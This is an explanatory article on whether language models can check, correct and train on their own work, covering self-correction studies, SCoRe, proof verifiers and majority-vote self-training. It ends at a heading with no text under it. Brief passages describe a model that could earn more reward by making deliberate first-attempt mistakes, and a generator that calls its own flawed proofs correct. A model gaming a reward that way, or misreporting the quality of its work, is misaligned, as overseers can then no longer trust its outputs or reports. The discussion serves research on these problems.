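A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. A well-calibrated model that misclassifies 20% of the test statements must therefore give wrong answers at least 39% of the time. For facts with no pattern to learn, Kalai and colleagues also give a bound based on the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

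The theorem implies that a calibrated model must be good at classifying statements if it rarely produces errors. But the model may not catch the errors it does make, because the theorem's test uses random errors rather than the model's own. For example, if a model gives a wrong birthday a probability of 90%, the classifier in the theorem will accept it.

The result is also compatible with the earlier one that, in the limit, producing true statements is easier than detecting false ones. A calibrated model has to match the whole range of its training text, so it can't keep to safe statements as the earlier generator could. The classification test also provides false examples, which the earlier detector lacked. A model can avoid Kalai's bound if it isn't calibrated, for example by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

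### Is checking easier in general?

Critics of the general claim point out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so examples from NP can't show that checking is usually easy. Outside NP, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop.

Defenders reply that a verifier doesn't have to judge every answer. It could accept only programs that stop within a minute, and have the generator try again whenever a check is inconclusive. This works as long as the generator can produce answers that are easy to check. But the verifier then favours those answers over equally good ones that are harder to check, which matters if the goal is to learn to solve harder problems.

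Whether software is easier to check than to write depends on what is being checked. A customer can see whether a website works, but not whether it has security holes. The programmer can stick to simple methods whose risks are well understood, while the person checking has to assess whatever methods the programmer chose. A program could check the code against a formal description of what it should do, but writing that description can take as much work as writing the code.

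Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, agrees in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people can't reliably find subtle bugs in a large body of code. But if another model points out a possible bug, a person can much more easily decide whether it is real. Finding a flaw is itself a kind of production, and checking a specific claim about one is easier. This doesn't help people catch flaws that the model misses.

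### Long proofs with one flaw

A proof is a chain of deductions from the assumptions to the conclusion. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that models might be better at checking proofs than writing them because a writer has to find the whole chain, while a verifier only has to check that each step follows. However, a proof with 99 correct steps and one wrong one is still invalid.

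Suppose a verifier checks a 100-step proof one step at a time, wrongly flags 1% of correct steps and catches 80% of wrong ones. It will accept 37% of correct proofs and 7% of proofs with a single flaw. If 10% of the generator's proofs are correct and the rest have one flaw each, about 35% of the accepted proofs will be correct. False alarms hardly change this share, because they reject flawed proofs almost as often as correct ones. If the flaws are so subtle that the verifier catches only 10% of them, the share falls to about 11%, barely above the original 10%. The share therefore depends far more on how subtle the flaws are than on how long the proof is.

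The benchmark *Hard2Verify* (2025) contains solutions to open-ended problems in advanced mathematics, with human judgments of each step. When three models checked their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly on all but a few problems. This is encouraging, but a verifier could get the same result without being able to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. Accepting every step would make the two shares equal, and rejecting every step would make the share judged correctly higher whenever fewer than half the steps were right.

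### Plans and results that come later

How easy a plan is to check depends on what the verifier has to establish. In a puzzle with fixed rules, such as moving blocks into a certain order, the verifier can follow the plan one move at a time and see whether it reaches the goal. If the plan must also be the shortest possible, the verifier has to rule out every shorter one, which may be as hard as finding the plan. Checking a real-world plan requires predicting how people will respond and how events will unfold, which takes the same knowledge as making the plan.

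Some work can't be judged properly until much later. A program may pass every test now but prove almost impossible to modify two years later, and a research project may look promising long before anyone knows whether its main idea is right. A model can still judge such work by features associated with past success, but those judgments are predictions, and the results that would correct them may take years.

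Davidson and colleagues treat matters of taste as a separate kind of gap, since a person can recognise great writing without being able to produce it. Models have also preferred the work of stronger models to their own. But without an objective measure of quality, it is hard to tell whether a model prefers a piece of writing because it is better or only because of a bias.

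## Self-critique and self-correction in language models

In self-correction, a model writes down what is wrong with an answer and then writes a new one, whereas a filter can only choose among answers the model has already written. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, credits two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, with establishing the usual loop of generating, criticising and revising.

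### Prompted critique

The loop uses the same model for all three steps. The model first answers the question. It then receives that answer with an instruction to review it and report any problems. Finally, it receives the question, the answer and the criticism, with an instruction to write a new answer. Software can repeat the criticism and revision for a fixed number of rounds, or until the model finds nothing to criticise.

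Early papers reported large gains from this loop. In 2023, Huang and colleagues repeated the tests on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), with up to two rounds of revision. In one version the model decided whether to keep its answer, and in the other the researchers used the true label to stop revision as soon as the answer was right.

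| Model and test | First answer | Revised without labels | Revised with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

When the models corrected themselves without labels, every score fell. GPT-4 initially got nine of 200 GSM8K questions wrong, but after self-correction it got 22 wrong. GPT-3.5's score fell most on CommonsenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant to the question. Huang and colleagues suggest that telling the model to find problems with its answer pushed it towards one of them.

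Guessing could produce some of the high scores achieved with labels. CommonsenseQA has five options per question. Someone who knew that GPT-3.5's first choice was wrong and had two guesses among the other four would find the right option half the time. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% the model reached with labels.

Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the instruction on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, including one that said the answer could equally be correct or incorrect. All three lowered accuracy on both tests.

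### Why early studies found gains

Huang and colleagues traced the earlier successes to three flaws in how researchers had tested self-correction. One was that researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

Some studies also compared methods that used different amounts of computation. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. With three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate, this method used nine responses per question and scored 83.0% on GSM8K. A majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%, and a vote over three scored 82.5%. Debate may have scored lower than the nine-response vote because copies that read each other's answers no longer make independent mistakes.

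Other gains came from an incomplete first instruction. On a test of writing text to given constraints, Self-Refine's original instructions led to scores of 53.0% before revision and 61.1% after. But the request for criticism described the task more fully than the first instruction had. When Huang and colleagues put the full description into the first instruction, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

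Kamoi and colleagues turned these lessons into conditions in their 2024 survey. They ask separately whether a model can improve its answers alone, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the result is better than what other methods produce with the same computation. For the first two questions, a fair test must start from the best answer the model can give. If the revision step has access to a search engine, for example, the first attempt should have it too.

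By this standard, the survey found no reliable evidence that prompting alone produces successful self-correction on general tasks. Self-correction did work when reliable outside feedback was available, or when developers had trained a model for it on a large amount of data. Prompting alone also worked on some unusually suitable tasks, such as those where the answer splits into parts. For example, a model that lists ten novels by one author can check each title with a separate question, which may be easier than getting the whole list right at once. In most of the work surveyed, the bottleneck was producing good feedback.

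### Where repeated revision leads

When a model keeps revising with a constant fix rate r and damage rate d, its accuracy moves towards the limit

L = r/(r + d).

At that point, each round spoils as many right answers as it fixes wrong ones. The distance from the limit shrinks by the same factor every round. If accuracy starts at a₀, then after t rounds it is

L + (1 − r − d)ᵗ(a₀ − L).

In the earlier example, with r = 0.30 and d = 0.08, the limit is 78.9% and the factor is 0.62.

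| Round | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 61.0% | 85.8% |
| 2 | 67.8% | 83.2% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 81.6% |
| 5 | 76.3% | 80.0% |
| No end | 78.9% | 78.9% |

A single round of revision raises a model's accuracy if it starts below the limit and lowers it if it starts above. The limit depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a model that fixes and spoils answers half as often reaches the same limit more slowly. If researchers use true labels to prevent changes to right answers, d is zero and the limit is 100% for any fix rate above zero. This is another reason why experiments with labels reveal so little about a model's own judgment.

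*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* tests the formula on eight models and eight sets of questions. The researchers estimated the two rates from one round of revision, used them to predict accuracy in the next rounds, and ran five rounds. The measured accuracy stayed close to the predicted curve and did not rise above the predicted limit. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same, as the formula implies.

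Their set-up makes constant fix and damage rates more likely, because each round repeated the question and included only the latest answer. The rates can still drift when some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a starting accuracy of 80%, a fix rate of 60% and a damage rate of 5%. The other half are hard, with a starting accuracy of 20%, a fix rate of 5% and a damage rate of 20%. The overall fix rate in the first round is 16% and the overall damage rate is 8%, so the formula predicts a limit of 66.7%. But the easy half settles at 92.3% and the hard half stays at 20%, for an average of 56.2%. Accuracy falls short of the prediction because the overall fix rate drops to about 10% as the easily fixed errors run out.

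### What later models do

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, report much better results for prompted critique than Huang and colleagues did. They tried a range of methods on about 100 questions from each of seven test sets. Self-Refine raised average accuracy on all six sets where they used it, by 1 point on everyday knowledge and 22 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When Reflexion could use outside tools, it raised average accuracy on GPQA and on all five sets for everyday knowledge and mathematics. Without tools, it lowered accuracy on five of those six sets, by up to 19 points.

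Some of these gains probably come from poor first answers. Average accuracy on GPQA before revision was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing in the test's usual four-option format. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, started at 63% on GSM8K and 20% on a set of programming problems, while a Qwen2.5 model less than a quarter of its size started at 90% and 79%. The low starting scores suggest that many first answers were incomplete or unreadable to the marking software, which would inflate the gains from revision.

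Tie and colleagues also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones on three of the sets. When the model wrote and answered checking questions about a draft, it fixed 32% of wrong GPQA answers and spoiled 8% of right ones. Its first answers were right 32% of the time, so these rates imply an increase to about 51%. On HotpotQA it fixed 52% and spoiled 7%, but 88% of its first answers were right, so the rates imply almost no change in accuracy. A method that searches for outside evidence spoiled 4.5% of right answers overall, compared with 7.5% for the checking questions.

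#### Recovering from planted errors

A model can also correct itself before it finishes an answer, by noticing a mistake while it is still writing. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They took the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert a mistake such as changing 1.5 to 15, and let the model under test continue as if it had written the altered text. The table shows how often it still reached the right answer on GSM8K.

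| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Even models without special training for long reasoning recovered from planted mistakes in a substantial share of cases, sometimes after writing a phrase such as "Wait a minute". DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, lost little accuracy. QwQ, another reasoning model, recovered far less often when the opening was in another model's style, so its checking seems to depend on familiar-looking text. Silver and colleagues caution that a model may detect planted mistakes more easily than its own, because it would have been unlikely to write the planted ones.

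#### Whose mistake it is

*Self-Correction Bench* also used planted errors, and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. It put the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. With a blind spot of that size, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message does so only 28.4% of the time when the error is in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model than most of those tested, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

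Training data may partly explain the blind spot. Words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", were rare in the example conversations used to train ordinary chatbots but common in text generated by reasoning models. Training a model further on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections cut the blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake cut it by 89% without further training.

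The effect was much smaller for natural errors. When researchers took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and attributed them to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest, whoever seemed to have made them.

#### Second thoughts in reasoning models

Reasoning models often keep working after they reach an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied the effect of this extra work in eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. They located every point in a solution where the model reached a possible final answer, and compared each answer with the next. In over 90% of cases, the model kept the answer it had, right or wrong. The share of cases in which it changed a wrong answer to a right one was mostly below 2%.

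The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. That is a small gain for so many tokens, but the share of errors fixed is larger. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of 2 points means that it fixed at least a tenth of its errors. The method also doesn't count mistakes that the model noticed and fixed before its first complete answer.

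Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on solutions that stopped after the first appearance of an answer or continued up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on the longer solutions made the models about 4 points more accurate. Nearly all of this gain came from better first answers, and later reflection contributed only 0.3 points. The examples of checking in the longer solutions therefore improved the models' problem solving but hardly improved their ability to correct themselves.

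#### Revising with nothing new to go on

When a model revises the same text many times, it tends to settle on one version. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested three small models in 144 sequences, each with ten rounds of revision, on arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection tasks. In the half that used self-critique alone, the share of the text that changed fell from 19% in the first two rounds to 9% by the sixth and seventh. Accuracy on the arithmetic and programming tasks stayed level or declined slightly, so the models were not simply settling on correct answers.

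The other sequences included one outside check at the third round, such as a calculation. The amount of change in the text then rose by 28%. More change doesn't necessarily mean more right answers, so this supports only the claim that outside information can lead a model to revise a draft that had stopped changing much. The three models are also old and were built for speed.

### Why imitating corrections fails

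If prompting is not enough, developers can train a model to correct itself, most obviously by having it imitate examples of successful corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash with competition mathematics. The last two columns show the fix and damage rates, calculated from the paper's results.

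| Training | First answer | Revised answer | Fix rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe, their own method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14% | 2% |

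A model trained only on successful corrections sees a wrong first answer in every example, so the training doesn't teach it when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples in which a right first answer stayed right made the model less likely to spoil right answers, but also less likely to fix wrong ones. In one case, it never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

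A model trained to imitate examples of corrections also learns to fix mistakes that it no longer makes. The examples contain errors the model made before this training, and the training changes which errors it makes. As training went on, the model became better at correcting its original first answers but worse at correcting its new ones.

Reinforcement learning avoids that mismatch because the model practises on its current mistakes. But ordinary reinforcement learning also failed to teach self-correction. On the training problems, a model can get the full reward by learning to give a better first answer and then repeating it, which is easier to learn than spotting an error. The first and second answers both became more accurate, but the gap in accuracy between them hardly grew.

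SCoRe discourages that shortcut in two stages. The first stage rewards the model for a right second answer and penalises it when its first answers move away from the original model's, so it can gain only by making better revisions. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second, equal to a constant times the change in correctness. If the constant is 2, a second answer earns 3 points for fixing an error and 1 for keeping a right answer, and loses 2 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

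Under this reward, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total of 3 points, while two right answers earn only 2, so a model could in principle score higher by making mistakes on purpose. There is little sign that this happened. The model's first answers in mathematics became more accurate, but on a set of programming problems it solved two fewer at the first attempt than before.

SCoRe improved revision mostly by teaching the model not to change right answers to wrong ones. The share of right answers it made wrong fell from 30% to 2%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from 10% to 14%. SCoRe's revised answers scored 64.4%, but they required a second attempt. The fairest comparison is the same model trained to give one good answer, which scored 61.8%. When Kumar and colleagues fixed the number of attempts at 32 per problem, voting over 16 solutions with one revision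 each raised accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 points for voting over 32 separate solutions.

SCoRe trains a model to correct itself using an outside signal, which was the true answer in mathematics and a set of tests in programming. The trained model then corrects itself without that signal. Kumar and colleagues trained it for only one round of revision, so the gain might not continue over further rounds.

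### A verifier for proofs, and a check on the verifier

SCoRe's reward depends on comparing a final answer with the true one. A proof has no final answer to compare, and a solution with the right answer can contain faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model, the verifier, to judge proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 to complete proofs, 0.5 to those with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to those with fatal flaws. The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof and gave it a score s′. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score.

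Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof a score of 0 gets full marks even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. A generator that acted on such criticism would try to repair the wrong thing. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second verifier, which judges whether the problems named in the first one's analysis are real and whether they justify the score. They trained it on mathematicians' ratings of such analyses, then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second one's rating. The second verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before.

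The researchers then trained a generator to write a proof together with an assessment of it. Before this training, a model asked to do both tended to call its proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. A model that wrote a fatally flawed proof and described the flaw accurately would earn 0.24, and one that claimed the same proof was perfect would earn nothing. A correct proof with an accurate assessment would earn 1. The generator could therefore earn the most by finding and fixing its own errors before finishing.

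As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled examples. Shao and colleagues produced these by running the verifier many times on each proof and having a second verifier confirm any problems it reported. If each run has an independent 10% chance of catching a subtle flaw, the chance that 64 runs all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the verifier can never recognise the flaw, more runs don't help.

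When it could generate many proofs and revise the best of them for up to 16 rounds, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to mathematicians who marked the results. With the same method, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs, so it had learned to recognise some errors it could not fix.

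The outside signal came from the mathematicians, who scored proofs and criticisms of proofs. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels entirely replaced new human ones. The verifiers that produced those labels had still learned from human judgments, and people checked that the labels matched experts' judgments.

### Learning to judge before learning to solve

Training a model to judge its own answers can also make it better at producing them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models with one of two kinds of reinforcement learning. One kind rewarded the models for solving mathematics problems, and the other rewarded them only for correctly judging whether their own solutions were right. Each batch in the second kind had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The table shows average accuracy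 on six sets of mathematics problems and how often each model correctly judged another model's solutions.

| Parameters | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
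| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained to judge solutions solved problems about as accurately as models trained to solve them. This may be because judging a solution often means working through the problem again, so the models practised both skills. The models trained to judge also wrote much shorter solutions, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens.

Chen and colleagues conclude that, although learning to judge improves solving, learning to solve does not improve judging. Their results support this for the two smaller models, but the largest improved at judging by 4.4 points after training to solve, almost as much as after training to judge. The asymmetry may therefore fade as models grow, though three models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

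The models judged their own solutions and were rewarded for correct verdicts. External software determined which verdict was correct by comparing each solution with a reference answer. Both kinds of training used the same labels and differed only in what the model had to do to earn the reward.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

A reference answer can show that a solution is wrong without showing where. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, get more detailed feedback from a full reference solution. A model that can't find the flaw in a plausible attempt can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. Their method runs two copies of one model, called the teacher and the student. The teacher sees the problem, the attempt and the reference solution, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt.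 They train the student to imitate the teacher's verdict and written feedback, and also reward it when its verdict is correct according to the true answer.

Training the student to imitate feedback written by the teacher also brought no improvement. The method worked when the student wrote the feedback itself and training moved its probability for each token towards the teacher's. Wu and Raghunathan attribute the failure of imitation to the same mismatch that affected imitated corrections. A student that has seen only the teacher's text faces unfamiliar text as soon as its own wording differs from the teacher's.

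With the trained verifier and up to 20 rounds of revision, Qwen3-8B reached 27.4% accuracy on mathematics problems that it had solved in less than 20% of attempts. Accuracy was 20.6% when the same model checked its work without the training. A model four times as large scored 17.8% with no checking. On science questions that Qwen3-8B had failed in every earlier attempt, accuracy was 1.5% without checking, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one.

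Better verdicts were only part of the reason. Another experiment used the true labels to judge each attempt, so only the written feedback varied. On the same mathematics problems, feedback from an untrained model raised final accuracy by 5.2 points compared with simply saying that the solution seemed incorrect. Feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points, so the verifier had also learned something about explaining errors.

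Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator inside the loop. It wrote a solution, revised it after receiving the verifier's feedback, and earned a reward if its final answer matched the true one. They began with a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the first attempt, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the same set of problems. The same amount of additional ordinary reinforcement learning produced no gain.

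In a variant of this experiment, the generator criticised its own attempts, without reference solutions or a trained verifier. Across the hard problems and those the model had never solved, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, close to the 31.2% it reached with the trained verifier. After 20 rounds of revision, accuracy was 43.3% with the trained verifier and 39.4% without it. This variant still used the true answers to decide which revisions earned a reward.

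## How a model can improve by training on its own judgments

The training methods in the previous section all relied on labels, even when the model also learned to judge its own work. A self-training loop replaces some or all of those labels with the model's judgments. The model samples several answers to each question, and a verifier judges them. The software keeps or rewards the better answers and adjusts the model's weights to make similar ones more likely. The updated model then repeats the process with more questions.

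In the earlier example, filtering raised the accuracy of a generator's answers from 40% to 57.1%. If training on the accepted answers makes the model reproduce their mix of right and wrong exactly, its first attempts will be 57.1% accurate without a verifier.

Engineers can train the model to imitate the accepted answers, or use reinforcement learning to reward it for producing them. They can also use preference training, which makes an accepted answer more likely relative to a rejected answer to the same question. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-improvement" for any such loop that runs without continuing human supervision, even if it includes outside verifiers or teacher models. In the stricter case of a closed loop, every judgment comes from the model being trained.

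### From pseudo-labels to majority votes

Self-training goes back to at least 1995. In the basic version, a classifier trained on a small labelled set predicts labels for a larger unlabelled set, and a new classifier trains on these pseudo-labels. In co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998, the classifiers see different parts of each example, such as the words on a web page and the links pointing to it. The method assumes that these parts are independent given the page's true topic, much like the assumption behind the three-source calculation.

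*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to step-by-step reasoning, using a six-billion-parameter language model and a few worked examples. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each training question. The researchers kept the reasoning whenever the final answer was correct, fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning they kept, and repeated the process with the new model.

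This loop stalls when the model stops solving new questions, because failed questions contribute nothing to training. To avoid this, the researchers showed the model the correct answer to each failed question, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times as large. The same small model reached 60.0% when trained to answer without reasoning. The loop still depended on outside information, because the researchers kept reasoning only if its final answer matched the known correct one. They didn't check the reasoning itself. With five options per question, a fifth of random guesses would pass this filter, along with whatever reasoning came before them.

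Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on test questions without using the true answers. The model generates 64 answers to each question, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 to answers that match it and 0 to the others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on the science questions in GPQA.

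Some of this gain probably came from finishing answers properly. Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. Before training, it scored 25.9% on the easiest problems and 22.3% on the hardest, so something other than difficulty was causing many of its failures. Training raised these scores to 71.2% and 39.2%. It also shortened the model's answers to the easiest problems from an average of 2,339 tokens to 624, under a limit of 3,072. Finishing answers properly is less likely to explain why DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME, because this reasoning model had a limit more than ten times as high.

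### Can a model learn anything from itself?

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, seems to rule out such gains. Let W be the facts about the world, M the model, and Z anything computed from the model alone, including its answers, its judgments and the new weights that result from training on them. Then

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If a model's training text contained no clue to who designed a certain bridge, no amount of sampling, voting and retraining will reveal the name.

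Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the inequality but argue that the gain is computational. Under the inequality, information counts as present no matter how much work it takes to extract. For example, the number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but most people would need some time to find them. Similarly, a good answer can be implicit in a model but take a lot of computation to produce, and training can reduce the computation needed.

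### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues call this process sharpening. It moves the model's probability towards the answers with the highest self-reward, which is a score for each answer that depends only on the model. This score could be the model's own verdict on the answer, or the share of its samples that reach the same conclusion. Their theorems mainly use the log-probability of the whole answer, log p(y | x).

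Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose the most likely next token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most likely whole answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely endings. It starts with B the other 40% of the time, and 90% of those answers have the same ending. At temperature zero, the model starts with A and gives an answer that has a 20% probability, although one of the answers starting with B has a 36% probability.

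Finding a model's most likely answer can be as hard as the hardest problems in NP, while computing the probability of a given answer is easy. But once an answer's probability is above 50%, each of its tokens must be more likely than all the alternatives combined, so sampling at temperature zero, which always picks the most likely next token, will produce it. Training therefore only has to raise the best answer's probability above 50%.

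Huang and colleagues analyse two ways of doing this. SFT-Sharpening, named after supervised fine-tuning, draws N answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest self-reward and trains the model to imitate it. RLHF-Sharpening adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the self-reward in place of people's ratings. It looks for the model that maximises

average self-reward − β × D,

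where D measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. If the self-reward is the log-probability, the exact solution raises every original probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β therefore produces a sharper model.

#### How many samples it takes

SFT-Sharpening can reinforce an answer only after sampling it. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes 10,000 samples on average to appear once, and there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples will all miss it. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average over questions of

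C = 1/p(y\* | x),

where y\* is the model's most likely answer. A low C means good coverage. A few questions can dominate this average. If y\* has a probability of 50% on 99 questions and 1 in 10,000 on one more, C is about 102, compared with 2 without the last question.

They prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns about the original model only by sampling its answers and reading their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C, apart from logarithmic factors. This minimum also grows with 1/ε², where ε is the share of questions on which the method may fail, so halving ε takes about four times as many samples. SFT-Sharpening comes close to this minimum. If a method draws extra samples only for the questions that need them, halving ε takes only about twice as many.

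Reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid the dependence on C by deliberately exploring unusual answers. In one simplified example, an answer's log-probability is, apart from a constant for each question, a weighted sum of d known features. The method can learn from common answers which features raise the sum, then look for an answer that combines them, even if the original model would almost never produce it. The number of samples it needs grows as a power of d, while SFT-Sharpening can need a number that grows exponentially with d. It isn't clear how far real language models have this structure.

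These theorems guarantee only that the model will reach the answer it scores highest, which may be wrong. In experiments, choosing the most likely of 50 answers beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but beat temperature zero for only some of them. One problem was that this rule favours short answers, which can leave out useful reasoning. Training Phi-3.5-Mini on its most likely answers raised its accuracy over its temperature-zero score by 19% on competition mathematics and 2% on GSM8K. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they may overstate the gain.

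### When the most popular answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives the right answer to question 1 in 40% of samples, and each of 12 wrong answers in 5%. On question 2, it gives the right answer in 30% of samples, one wrong answer in 45%, and each of five other wrong answers in 5%. The table shows the results of applying the RLHF-Sharpening formula to these percentages, with each answer treated as a single piece of text.

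| Sharpening | Question 1, right answer | Question 2, right answer | Question 2, popular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| β = 1 | 84% | 30% | 66% |
| β = 0.5 | 98% | 23% | 77% |
| β = 0.25 | over 99.9% | 12% | 88% |

Sharpening and voting both lead to the right answer on question 1 and the wrong one on question 2. When voting uses 64 samples, the right answer almost always wins on question 1, but it beats the popular wrong answer on question 2 only about 8% of the time. With 256 samples, that 8% falls to about 0.3%.

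Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate bad luck in sampling from a popular answer that is actually wrong. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right with probability ρ, the chance that m samples produce a different winner from unlimited sampling is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

Drawing more samples reduces the sampling error in the vote, but when the model's most likely answer is wrong, it also makes that answer more certain to win. A model generally can't detect that its most likely answer is wrong without outside information, so Wang and colleagues address only the sampling error, by making training more cautious where the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons.

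Repeating the loop can reinforce errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cases where a wrong but common answer earns the reward and takes a larger share of the vote each round. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the right answer may not be the most common one, especially on complex problems, and that voting discards any information in the less common answers.

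Zuo and colleagues nevertheless found large gains on AIME, where only 37% of the pseudo-labels were right at first. They attribute the gains to the individual rewards, 92% of which were still correct. When the pseudo-label is wrong, most other wrong answers don't match it, so they correctly receive 0. But training can still move in the wrong direction when most rewards are correct. Suppose the most popular answer is wrong and appears in 17% of samples, the right answer appears in 3%, and the other 80% are scattered wrong answers. Then 80% of the rewards are correct, but training reinforces only the most popular wrong answer.

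Learning across questions is a better explanation. If training affected each question separately, a model's accuracy could rise only to about the level of its original majority vote. But in one test on AMC, another mathematics competition, a model's single-answer accuracy after training was more than 20 points above that of its original 16-answer vote. On MATH-500, training on votes did nearly as well as training on the true answers to the same questions. What the model learned from some questions, even if only to finish its answers, probably helped it with others, so that a right answer that started second in the vote could move into first.

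### How a student can beat its own pseudo-labels

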